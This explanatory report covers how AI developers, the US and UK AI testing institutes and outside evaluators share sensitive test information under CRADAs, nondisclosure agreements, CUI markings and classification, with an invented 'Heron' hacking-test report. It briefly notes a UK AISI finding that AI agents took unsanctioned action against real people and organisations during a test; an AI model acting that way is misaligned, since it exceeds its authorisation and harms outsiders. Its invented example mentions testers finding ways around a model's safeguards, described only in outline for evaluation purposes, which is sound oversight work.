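# How governments and outside evaluators share sensitive information about AI models

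## Who tests AI models and what information the tests produce

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards resist misuse. Companies that build advanced models run these tests, and since 2023 governments and outside organisations have run them too, sometimes on models not yet available to the public. They mostly test whether a model could help someone hack into computers or make a biological or chemical weapon.

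Testers end up with sensitive material. Some of it is the company's trade secrets, some would help a criminal, and the test questions stop working as a test once they circulate. But other people need the same material to fix the model, check the company's claims about it, or avoid running the same test twice. Most of the contracts and rules in this field are meant to get the material to those people and nobody else.

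Four types of organization handle sensitive information about AI models. The developer is the company that builds the model. A government agency tests the model for the country where the developer works, and a foreign agency does the same for another country. A third-party evaluator is any other company, charity or research group that tests the model.

### The American and British institutes

The United States and Britain each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In December 2024, according to the British institute (UK AISI), the two published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. In February 2025 UK AISI changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and kept its initials. On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).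 According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In FedScoop's view, the centre's main job remained much the same.

By October 2026 the American centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which Reuters used on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The likely cause is an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House says the old term undersells the technology. The order covers agencies' websites, reports and other non-statutory documents (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). It defines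 "Super Intelligence" as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, so the new name does not mean that the centre has moved on to more powerful systems. Most of the centre's agreements and published tests still carry the name CAISI.

It is not settled who the centre answers to. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, adds that the centre has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some critics quoted in the story fear that officials close to the president could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

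### What each party needs from the others

A developer knows its own model better than anyone, but governments employ experts on subjects it may know little about, such as how a hostile state plans a cyberattack or how a chemist would scale up a nerve agent. Microsoft, which has agreements with both institutes, makes roughly this case in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, arguing that the government's expertise and its own experience of running AI systems at scale let the two anticipate risks better together. Companies also want outside assessments because buyers and legislators have reason to discount a company's praise of its own product. In return, developers want evaluators to keep their secrets.

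The agency needs the model above all, preferably before release and without its safeguards. If a model refuses to write an attack, the tester can't learn whether it is able to write one. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of contracts with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, reports that developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists, so a test may in practice involve several agencies with different habits about secrecy. Some of the work is classified. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations only, and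 since *Executive Order 14409* (2026) the government has also used a classified test of hacking ability to select models for review before release.

Foreign agencies mainly lack access and know-how. After UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that it could exploit security weaknesses, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI is itself a foreign agency to American developers and has had to negotiate access. It lists a 2025 partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data access and joint publications, and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under agreements those companies signed with the British government.

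The third-party evaluator has the weakest bargaining position. It needs access from the developer, often needs subject knowledge from the government, and usually wants to publish because its reputation depends on public work. In return, it can offer skill and spare capacity. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such exchange. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry, drawing on its knowledge of which dangers mattered, and Scale contributed its expertise in building tests.

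### An invented test report

In this invented example, a developer has finished a model called Heron and plans to release it in six weeks. A government agency wants to know how well Heron can break into computer networks, so the developer supplies a version with the safeguards removed. The agency hires a small security company that has built a simulated corporate network with planted weaknesses.

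The testers run Heron on this network ten times, and it takes over the whole network in six of those runs. In one run it also finds a flaw that nobody planted, in a file-transfer program that thousands of real companies use. On the last day the developer switches the safeguards back on, and the contractor finds two ways around them. The agency and the contractor then write a 20-page report.

| Pages | What is on them | Kind of information |
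|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Heron's six successes in ten attempts, and the judgement that it is a better hacker than any released model | Scores and conclusions |
| 3–4 | The private connection to Heron, its settings, and the login arrangements | Access to the model |
| 5–7 | The developer's account of how it trained Heron and how its misuse filter works | Technical details |
| 8–11 | A map of the simulated network, the planted weaknesses and the scoring rules | Test questions and methods |
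| 12–17 | Logs of Heron's commands, including a working attack on the file-transfer program | Raw transcripts |
| 18–20 | The two ways round the safeguards, and changes that would close them | Advice on fixes |

If the whole report gets one level of protection, that level has to be high enough for page 14, the most dangerous page, which contains the working attack. Pages 1 and 2 would then be just as secret.

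### Six kinds of information

The developer decides who gets **access to the model** and in what form. The weakest form is the product that any customer can use. A stronger one is a private connection with the safeguards off, and the strongest is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Leaked access is worse than any leaked description of the model, because a thief who gets into Heron with its safeguards off has the hacking tool itself.

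Poor access also makes test results less certain, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows. The two agencies ran only a selection of their tests on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models.

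**Technical details** also belong to the developer: how it trained the model, on what data, with how much computing power, and how the safeguards work. Rivals would pay for most of this, and details of the safeguards could help attackers get around them. But a tester who gets none of this information may misread the results. In the K3 assessment, the agencies disabled the system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full capabilities. Anyone who didn't know that would take the scores for those of the products on sale. A tester can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a filter's refusals to a lack of ability in the model.

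**Test questions and methods** usually belong to whoever wrote them, which in the Heron case is the contractor. If the questions reach the internet or a developer, they can end up in the training data for the developer's next model, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers. The only remedy is to write a new test. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, which is why the company held back the DualChem questions. Details of method can also be dangerous in themselves, if even posing a question about a chemical weapon takes real expertise.

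Testers tend to underrate the drawbacks of keeping tests secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether a hidden test is any good, and every agency that wants one has to build its own. UK AISI and CAISI used one public test and one partly secret test for K3. Carnegie Mellon University built the public one, ExploitBench, from recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Because it is public, other laboratories can repeat the measurement. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network. NIST published an outline of it (32 steps, about 20 machines, roughly 20 hours' work for a human expert) and described its limits, such as having no one defending the network. Readers can use this information to judge roughly what a score means, but a developer could not train a model on it.

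**Raw transcripts** record everything the testers typed and everything the model wrote or did in reply. Only a contract can settle who owns them, because the tester wrote the instructions and the developer's model produced the answers. They are also the hardest kind of information to share safely, because they contain the other kinds too. Heron's logs include a working attack, details of the contractor's network layout and, in places, evidence of how Heron's filter behaves.

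Transcripts are the best evidence a test produces, because a score of six out of ten does not show whether the model was skilful, lucky or cheating, or what else it did along the way. During what was meant to be a routine cyber test, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", which a score alone would not have shown. It published an incident report.

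**Scores and conclusions** come from the tester but concern somebody else's product. A bad result can reduce the developer's sales, and thieves can learn from a very high hacking score which model is worth stealing. These are fairly weak reasons for secrecy compared with the reasons for hiding an attack or a test question, because nobody can learn how to do anything harmful from a score alone. Scale could report, without releasing the DualChem questions, that models got about half of them right and mostly answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Customers and legislators who never see such results have to rely on the developer's word.

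CAISI publishes more about individual Chinese models than about American ones. All four models with their own entries in NIST's 2026 list of the centre's publications are Chinese. The list also has an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, so the Associated Press's report that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too strong if taken literally. The AP also reported that Congress began asking that month why the centre's model reports had stopped appearing. In the written findings on K3, that model has its own result, an average of 17 steps completed in the simulated attack, while the American models appear only as a group, "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", with an average of 28.5. The centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, which suggests that the public sees only a small part of what it learns about American ones.

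**Advice on fixes** comes from the agency, but it is of little use until the developer has it. NIST gives "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of the May 2026 agreements. Timing matters more for this kind of information than for the others. Until the developer repairs Heron, pages 18 to 20 show how to get past its safeguards. After the repair, they are mostly harmless, and other developers whose filters have the same weaknesses would benefit from reading them.

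The flaw in the file-transfer program is harder to handle because the company that can repair it, the program's maker, is not one of the four parties. It has no contract with the developer, the agency or the contractor, and it does not know that the test took place. Until one of the parties tells the company about the flaw, thousands of its customers remain vulnerable to an attack described in full on page 14.

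## Agreements that protect a developer's proprietary data

Before the developer in the invented example lets anyone log in to Heron, it will want the agency's promises in writing. It is in a good position to ask, because it can refuse to take part. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with the two institutes voluntary. (A company that signs voluntarily may still bind itself by signing, so "voluntary" is no guide to how strong the terms are.)

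At NIST, CAISI's parent, the two sides write a research plan that sets out the work and how long it should take. They attach it to the standard terms, list any exceptions in an appendix, and sign. The plan deserves care because NIST's standard terms let the agency use a company's secrets only for the purposes described in the plan. Approval can also be slow. By law, the head of the agency can reserve 30 days to reject a cooperative research agreement or demand changes. Heron's developer has six weeks until release, so ideally it would have signed before finishing the model.

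### Memoranda, nondisclosure agreements and CRADAs

The loosest option is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two sides intend to do. NIST's *Agreement Authorities*, a table of the agreements the agency uses, describes the memorandum as "non-binding" and lists only state agencies and public universities as partners, but Anthropic and OpenAI each signed one in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) also described these as not legally binding. If a secret leaks under a memorandum, the company cannot sue for breach of contract. It can threaten to stop sending models, which the agency has no other way to get before release. It can also rely on the Trade Secrets Act and the other general laws that restrict what federal employees may reveal.

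A nondisclosure agreement is binding but covers only confidentiality. It suits early conversations, when a developer wants to describe a model without committing to a test. Under NIST's strict reading, an employee who shares a company's information with a colleague in another division breaks the agreement if that colleague has not signed it. A test that needs experts in both chemistry and hacking may therefore require many people to sign.

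A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a binding contract for joint research. It includes confidentiality terms, so the parties don't need a separate nondisclosure agreement. A federal statute also forbids the agency from disclosing secrets the company brings to the work.

| | Memorandum of understanding | Nondisclosure agreement | CRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | None | Binding on confidentiality | Binding on the whole project |
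| If the agency breaks its word | The company can stop cooperating | The company can claim breach of contract | Under NIST's standard form, the signatories try to settle, and either side can leave |
| The company's existing secrets | General law only | The contract, plus general law | The contract, a specific statutory ban on disclosure, and general law |
| New results | No special protection | Whatever the contract covers | The agency may protect them for up to five years |

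15 U.S.C. 3710a defines a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) as "any agreement" under which a federal laboratory contributes staff, facilities or other resources (but not money) to specified research and an outside party contributes resources of its own, so a document's title does not settle whether it is a CRADA. A lawyer could argue that a memorandum committing both sides to joint testing is a CRADA in substance. That would be harder to argue about a document that commits neither side to anything, and a developer with a valuable model would be unwise to depend on the argument.

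The definition of a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) excludes procurement contracts, in which the government buys something. Scale AI has a CRADA with the centre, announced in February 2025, so the statute covers the secrets Scale shares under it. The security company in the Heron example is a hired contractor, so this law does not protect it.

### Secrets the company brings and results the work creates

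Paragraph (c)(7) of the statute protects information a company brings to the research more strongly than information the research produces. The agency must not disclose trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information, that it obtains from its partner in the course of the research. This ban has no expiry date, and the laboratory's director has no discretion over it. The definition of confidential information comes from FOIA, the public-records law.

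Congress made protection of new results optional. The director may protect a result for up to five years after it is developed, including by exempting it from FOIA requests. This power covers only results that would have been trade secrets or confidential commercial information if the company had supplied them.

If Heron's developer gives the agency a written description of its misuse filter, the agency has to keep that description secret indefinitely. If the agency then discovers that the filter misses requests written in a certain format, that finding would be much more useful to an attacker than the description. But the finding is a result, so its protection lasts five years at most, and only if the director chooses to grant it.

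Five years of protection is long enough for a test score, because the model will be obsolete well before then, but it is short for a set of chemistry questions, because the chemistry of a nerve agent doesn't go out of date. The agency can extend protection to a total of 30 years, but only where the information could reasonably need that long "to reach commercialization", and the statute's example is nuclear technology. Dangerous test questions fit this condition poorly because they aren't being developed for sale. Congress wrote the law to help companies profit from government research, and it works poorly as a way to keep hazardous knowledge from spreading.

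A general description of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) by NIST (2009, updated 2025) gives a five-year limit on protecting both the information a company provides and the information the project generates. The statute sets no such limit for information the company provides, so a developer should make sure its contract follows the statute.

### NIST's standard CRADA, clause by clause

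NIST's standard *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) gives a good idea of the terms a company gets if it doesn't negotiate, and of where it has reason to. NIST wrote the form for laboratory research in general, five years before the United States had an AI institute, so the contracts that AI developers sign may differ from it.

The form defines proprietary information as confidential scientific, business or financial information that the company provides to NIST and has developed "exclusively at private expense". A model's training method would normally qualify, but on a plain reading it would not if the company developed it partly with a government grant. The definition also covers data that the company creates during the project by itself and at its own facilities. Test results are therefore the developer's proprietary information if the developer runs the test in its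 own building and sends them to NIST, but they fall into the weaker category if NIST's staff run the same test.

Information is not proprietary in six cases: NIST already had it, it is public through no fault of NIST's, NIST received it from somebody with no duty of confidentiality, the company itself gave it to somebody with no such duty, NIST disclosed it with the company's written approval, or NIST developed it independently. A developer can easily lose protection by accident. If one of its engineers explains a safeguard to a customer without a nondisclosure agreement, NIST may no longer have to keep that information confidential either.

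Independent development is a hard concept to apply to AI testing. A tester who works out how a filter behaves by probing it has done the work alone, but with access that the company supplied. NIST may claim independence only if it worked "without reference to information disclosed hereunder". It is unclear whether a login to a model counts as disclosed information, so a developer would be sensible to settle the point in the appendix.

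The company must put a notice on all the proprietary information it delivers, and it must deliver no more than the plan requires. The notice has to be there on delivery, and the confidentiality article has no grace period for adding a forgotten one. An unmarked document may still be proprietary, because neither the form's definition nor the statute's ban depends on a notice, but the company would have to argue this with people who had no warning.

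A bigger gap is that the confidentiality article has no procedure for information shared in conversation. Testers and engineers spend hours on calls, where they share much of the useful detail, and nobody can put a notice on a call. Under other contracts, the company usually sends a written summary with the notice on it soon afterwards, and a careful developer would do the same here even without a clause requiring it.

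NIST must not give proprietary information to any other person, company or "other entity" without the company's written consent. The article makes no exception for contractors. NIST must still release what FOIA or a court requires, after promptly telling the company about the request, and the company agrees not to hold NIST liable. Government employees also keep their right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, regardless of the contract's confidentiality terms.

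All these duties bind NIST and protect the company. By definition, proprietary information comes from the company, so the confidentiality article does not require the company to keep NIST's secrets. This matters in AI testing, where the agency's main secret is the test, but hardly matters if the two are developing a new alloy together.

The clause on results makes this worse because it requires each side to give the other all "CRADA Data", meaning all recorded information first produced in the work. Each side may use that data for its own purposes. Taken literally, this entitles a developer to the transcripts of a government test, including the questions. It also does not clearly stop the developer from training its next model on them, so an agency that wants to reuse a test needs a different clause.

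Each side must give the other 30 days to review any text about the results before publishing it. The reviewer looks for proprietary information and inventions that have not yet been patented. It has no right to object to a score just because it is embarrassing. The reviewer is also not instructed to look for material that would help an attacker, so a text could pass review and still be dangerous to publish.

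Each side owns the inventions of its own staff, and the two share ownership of joint inventions. The government gets a free licence to use inventions that come out of the project. The statute requires NIST to offer the company an option on an exclusive commercial licence to what NIST's staff invent. This is an odd incentive for safety work, because if a government scientist invents a patentable way to block misuse while testing one company's model, that company may be able to keep its rivals from using it, at least within the field the licence covers.

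Either party can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and NIST can end it immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of its partner. When the agreement ends, NIST must return or destroy any material the company provided, unless the two agree otherwise. This clause is in an article about equipment, and it is debatable whether a copy of a model's weights counts as "material". The statutory ban on disclosure has no end date, so the company's trade secrets should stay protected after the agreement ends.

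The agreement gives developers few remedies. NIST promises its "best efforts" to maintain confidentiality but does not guarantee it. Disputes go to the people who signed the agreement, and if they can't reach a joint decision, either party may terminate immediately. The disputes article doesn't provide for an arbitrator or payment. In practice, a developer's protection comes from the agency's wish to see the developer's next model and from the laws that bind federal employees personally.

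### Agreements that NIST wrote for AI

NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* settles several questions the standard form leaves open. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a NIST programme in which ordinary users and professional testers talk to companies' chatbots while NIST records the conversations. The chatbot stays on the company's servers, and NIST gets a login and connecting software.

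The agreement treats the login and the software as proprietary, but not what the chatbot writes. NIST may publish the conversations once it has removed the users' personal details, and may share them with other companies in the programme. The company may release only its own chatbot's half of a conversation. Contractors may run the interface and handle the logs, but NIST remains responsible for its obligations. NIST deletes the company's software and login details within 60 days of the project's end, but may securely keep one copy to show that it has complied with record-keeping and other rules. If the company pulls out early, NIST must stop using the chatbot within 30 days but can keep using the conversations it already has.

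These rules are clear and generous to the public. NIST can safely be this open because its tests cover television spoilers, meal planning and navigation. Under the same terms, Heron's attack on the file-transfer program would be a non-proprietary chatbot reply that NIST could publish. NIST reserves the right to remove replies that are "offensive or otherwise inappropriate", which would presumably cover a working attack, though the clause seems to have been written with rude replies in mind.

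NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that work on AI measurement, which it announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and renamed the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. Members sign a CRADA written for the consortium, and NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describe how an amendment has changed it. The member's agreement must name every person who contributes, even someone who helps briefly and informally, and a new colleague cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment. This is tedious, but it produces a list of everyone who has had access.

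The amended agreement also restricts publicity. Members may describe their part in the consortium only in a set paragraph that NIST supplies, and they must send NIST the draft of any opinion piece for clearance. They may repost NIST's own announcements on social media. These rules protect NIST, not trade secrets. NIST is reasonably worried that companies would advertise membership as a seal of approval, but the rules also mean that the organisations closest to the work need permission to discuss it in public.

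### What is public about CAISI's agreements with developers

No developer's testing agreement with CAISI is public. What outsiders know comes from announcements.

The 2024 memoranda gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to advise both companies on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British counterpart. That required deciding how much of the companies' information to share with the British institute, but the announcement did not explain how this would be decided.

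Some results have become public, mostly through the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in an OpenAI product and reported them privately, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the government's notice about the same work, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the two companies' blogs for details. Letting developers disclose flaws in their own products first makes sense because they know when the flaws are fixed, but it also lets them choose which flaws the public hears about.

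On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the agreements allow assessments before and after release and support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* states that the models will undergo classified testing, which NIST did not promise.

Press reports also disagreed about which older agreements the government had renegotiated. NIST's announcement mentions "previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk identified these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Nextgov/FCW described them as earlier deals with the three companies in the new announcement. MeriTalk is probably right, since the 2024 agreements are the ones NIST had announced. Nobody has published what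 changed, or whether the new versions are still non-binding memoranda.

Microsoft has described its agreement in a little more detail, saying that it and NIST will develop "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for testing how models misbehave under attack. If the agreement is a CRADA, any dataset the two build together counts as a result of the agreement and can be protected for five years. Microsoft gives no confidentiality terms but promises to share what it learns.

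The number of government agencies with access to developers' data has grown since 2024. CAISI's predecessor set up and chaired the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024. Its first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Members help design tests, attack models together and write joint risk assessments.

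NIST has good reason to share proprietary information with other agencies, because the people who understand nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department and not at NIST. But NIST's standard form requires the developer's written consent before an "other entity" sees that information, and the term appears to include other agencies. Some of the people who see it are not federal employees, since contractors run most of the national laboratories. The developers' agreements presumably contain a general consent, but it is unknown whether that consent lets each agency keep copies or use what it learns for its own purposes.

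The centre's new ties to the White House raise the same question. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting is harder to reconcile than formal reporting with a contract that limits who may see a document and for what purpose.

The unpublished terms include nearly everything a lawyer would check first: what counts as proprietary, whether the developer has to mark it, how long the agency keeps it, which other agencies may see it, who can delay publication, and what happens after a leak. Publishing these terms would reveal no trade secrets. NIST publishes its standard form and the ARIA agreement without evident harm. A blank version of the developers' agreement would let outsiders judge whether CAISI is free to report a bad result.

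Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that on 11 May, a few days after the announcement, the Commerce Department's link to it led to an error page, and later to CAISI's website. The department and the White House did not respond to questions, and Reuters found no reason for the change. The report is sound, but its significance is limited because the missing page was a press announcement, and the contracts behind it had never been public. NIST's website carries the announcement in full, with its original date, so either this was a second copy or somebody restored the page.

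### The Heron report under a standard CRADA

Suppose Heron's developer and the agency signed NIST's standard form without changes, and the developer marked everything it handed over. The agency hired the security company under an ordinary procurement contract.

| Pages of the report | Status under the standard form | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, scores | A result, which the agency may publish after a 30-day review | The developer cannot veto a bad score |
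| 3–4, access to Heron | The developer's proprietary information | The contractor needs the login, which requires the developer's written consent |
| 5–7, training and filter | The developer's proprietary information | Anything that the developer has told outsiders without a duty of confidentiality |
| 8–11, the test network | The contractor's material, outside the confidentiality article | The developer has not promised to keep it secret |
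| 12–17, transcripts | A result, which both sides receive | The working attack, unless it counts as commercial information |
| 18–20, ways round the safeguards | A result, mixed with the developer's secrets | The agency's own findings, after five years at most |

The developer does fairly well under the agreement. Its login details and its account of the filter get the strongest protection available, and the 30-day review period helps it in a way the drafters may not have intended. If the testing and the report take two weeks, only 28 days remain before Heron's release, so customers will be using Heron before the agency can publish the score unless the developer agrees to a shorter review.

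The contractor is poorly protected. Its network existed before the project, and it has no agreement with the developer. The map on pages 8 to 11 is now part of a report the project produced, so the developer can argue that the agency owes it a copy. The agency could leave those pages out of the developer's version, but it would need an exception in the appendix to be sure it had the right to. The contractor could also insist on its own contract with the developer.

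This kind of agreement suits page 14 least, because the attack on the file-transfer program is not obviously anyone's trade secret. The developer doesn't own the program, and the agency has nothing to sell. If the attack fails the statute's hypothetical test, the director cannot use the CRADA law to withhold it, and the agency needs another legal ground. Agreements about commercial secrets don't protect this kind of information well, which is one reason governments also use markings and classification.

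The form also doesn't require anyone to tell the program's maker about the flaw. The agency could probably send a private warning, since the 30-day review applies only to public disclosure. But a developer might object that the transcripts reveal how Heron works, and the argument could take weeks. A sentence in the appendix would avoid this argument by allowing the agency to warn the maker of any product immediately if the tests reveal a flaw in it.

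## Markings that say who may read a document

A contract binds the people who signed it, but most readers of a test report have never seen the contract. An engineer who receives pages 18 to 20 of the Heron report is unlikely to look up a research agreement to find out whether a colleague may see them too, so a marking on the page shows who may read it. The government can also mark information that the CRADA law doesn't protect, such as the working attack on page 14, if some other law or policy allows it to.

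American agencies have one set of markings for sensitive unclassified information and another for classified information. Cybersecurity teams in many countries use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), and companies choose their own markings for their documents.

### Controlled unclassified information

Until 2010 each agency made up its own labels, such as "for official use only" and "sensitive but unclassified". There were more than 100 of them, according to the Federal Register's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), and officials often had to guess what another department's label required. Executive Order 13556, which President Obama signed in November 2010, replaced them all with controlled unclassified information (CUI), and the old labels are now void. The detailed rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), and was still in force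 in June 2026.

Information must meet two conditions to count as controlled unclassified information (CUI). First, an agency, or someone acting on its behalf, must have created the information or hold it. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or specifically permit agencies to control it, so an official's feeling that a page is sensitive isn't enough. A developer's account of its misuse filter isn't CUI while it is on the developer's own servers, but the copy the developer gives to an agency can be.

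CUI is either Basic or Specified. If a law requires agencies to protect information without specifying how, the information is CUI Basic and gets a standard set of protections. If the law sets its own controls, the information is CUI Specified. Specified does not mean more secret, because those controls may be stricter than the standard ones or just different.

Agencies may use only the categories in the National Archives' *CUI Registry*. Proprietary business information (PROPIN) fits the developer's technical details and probably the contractor's test network. Information systems vulnerability information (ISVI) is the closest match for the attack on page 14. The export-controlled category (EXPT) could cover results that would help somebody build a weapon. According to *CUI and Export Controls*, a guide from the security firm TrustedSec, not all CUI must stay in the United States and not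 all export-controlled information is CUI, though contractors often believe otherwise.

The marking goes in a banner at the top of the page. A full one looks like this:

CUI//SP-EXPT/PROPIN//NOFORN

A CUI marking begins with "CUI" or "CONTROLLED". The categories follow a double slash, with single slashes between them and "SP-" in front of any that are Specified. Any limit on who may receive the document follows another double slash. For CUI Basic, "CUI" alone is enough, as explained in a training class by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2021), which runs the programme from within the National Archives. The document must also name the agency that designated the information and, where feasible, give a date or event on which control ends.

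The normal rule on sharing is generous. Agencies should let people have CUI if this serves a lawful government purpose and no law forbids it. An agency that wants a narrower circle has to pick from a fixed list of limits, which includes these:

| Limit | Who may receive the document | Possible trouble in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign governments or organisations, and no one who isn't a US citizen | Excludes the developer's foreign engineers |
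| FED ONLY | Federal executive-branch employees and the armed forces | Excludes the developer and the contractor |
| FEDCON | The same people, plus federal contractors who need it for their contract | May exclude a developer that has only a CRADA |
| NOCON | No federal contractors, though state, local and tribal employees may have it | Excludes the contractors who run most national laboratories |
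| DL ONLY | Only the people or organisations on an attached list | Somebody has to keep the list up to date |
| REL TO USA, GBR | The United States and the named countries, here Britain | Does not replace the developer's consent |
| DISPLAY ONLY | The named countries may see it but not keep a copy | Foreign testers cannot check the details later |

FEDCON is the marking most likely to cause problems. The registry defines a contractor as someone with a contract to do a specific job, supply labour and materials, or sell products or services to the government. Heron's security company clearly qualifies, but the developer may not, because a CRADA is not a procurement contract. An agency that marks its advice on fixes FEDCON could therefore be withholding it from the developer, the only company able to use it.

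Only the agency that designated the information may impose or approve these limits. A developer, for example, cannot add NOFORN to an agency's report to keep the British from reading it.

### What CUI requires of companies

The CUI rule binds federal agencies directly but reaches companies only through agreements, so a company has a contractual duty to follow a CUI banner only if it has signed one. Agencies should sign an agreement with a company before sharing CUI whenever feasible. If they can't, and their mission requires them to share anyway, they must tell the company that the government "strongly encourages" it to protect the information.

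A company that agrees to protect CUI Basic on its own computers normally has to meet NIST SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for systems outside the government. The second revision has 110 requirements, covering matters such as who can log in and what software may run.

Defense contractors have worked under such requirements since 2017, but many contractors of civilian agencies have not. The government proposed a standard contract clause for them in the Federal Register (2025) and published a revised version on 23 June 2026. The clause was still a proposal on 7 October, when Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* that procurement lawyers thought the final rule could arrive by the end of the year, and probably no later than the end of President Trump's term.

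The proposal would help with the most common complaint about CUI, that it is unclear what counts. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) explains that the agency would fill in a form for each contract, listing the CUI involved and who has to mark it. Contractors would have to meet the third revision of SP 800-171, pass the same duties on to subcontractors, and report any CUI incident within 72 hours of discovering it, up from eight hours in the 2025 version. One exemption would suit AI testing. If testers view Heron's logs through a remote desktop that sends only a picture to their laptops, the rule would not cover those laptops.

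The new clause would cover Heron's security company but not the developer, so the agency would have to write any CUI duties for the developer into the CRADA.

Checks on whether companies comply are weak. In July 2026 the Defense Department suspended the next phase of its certification programme, which would have required outside assessors to inspect contractors' security from November. It blamed the cost and a shortage of assessors, and began a 60-day review. Contractors must still meet the requirements, but for now they mostly assess themselves. A company that lies about its security could face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act.

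### Ending or challenging a CUI marking

An agency should end control as soon as the information no longer needs it. Under the marking section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), an agency can have control end automatically on an event only if any authorised holder can verify that the event has happened. It could use "on Heron's public release", but it could use "when the developer has repaired the filter" only if the developer announces the repair. A leak never ends control, and the end of control does not by itself authorise anybody to publish.

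Anyone who legitimately holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) can challenge its marking, anonymously if they like. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give a timetable and protect the challenger from retaliation. If the parties cannot settle the dispute, it can go to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), and on appeal to the President. The holder must keep following the marking until the dispute is resolved. The process could take too long to help a developer six weeks from release.

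Agencies may not use CUI markings to conceal negligence, ineptitude or embarrassment, but the rule gives outsiders no right to sue an agency that does. FOIA's own tests, not the marking, determine whether a member of the public can obtain the document.

### Classified information

Executive Order 13526, which Obama signed in December 2009, sets three levels of classification. They depend on how much a leak could reasonably be expected to harm national security. The levels are Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". (Information on nuclear weapons has a separate law.)

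Far fewer people can classify information than can designate it as CUI. The power to classify belongs to the President, the Vice President, and agency heads and other officials who have received it by designation or delegation. Commerce Department regulations give it to the Secretary and the Secretary's delegates, but only up to the Secret level. An ordinary CAISI tester who finds something alarming therefore cannot classify it, and has to protect the finding and send it to an official who can decide. Staff with a clearance can, however, apply an existing classification to a new document that repeats the classified information, and most classified documents are classified this way.

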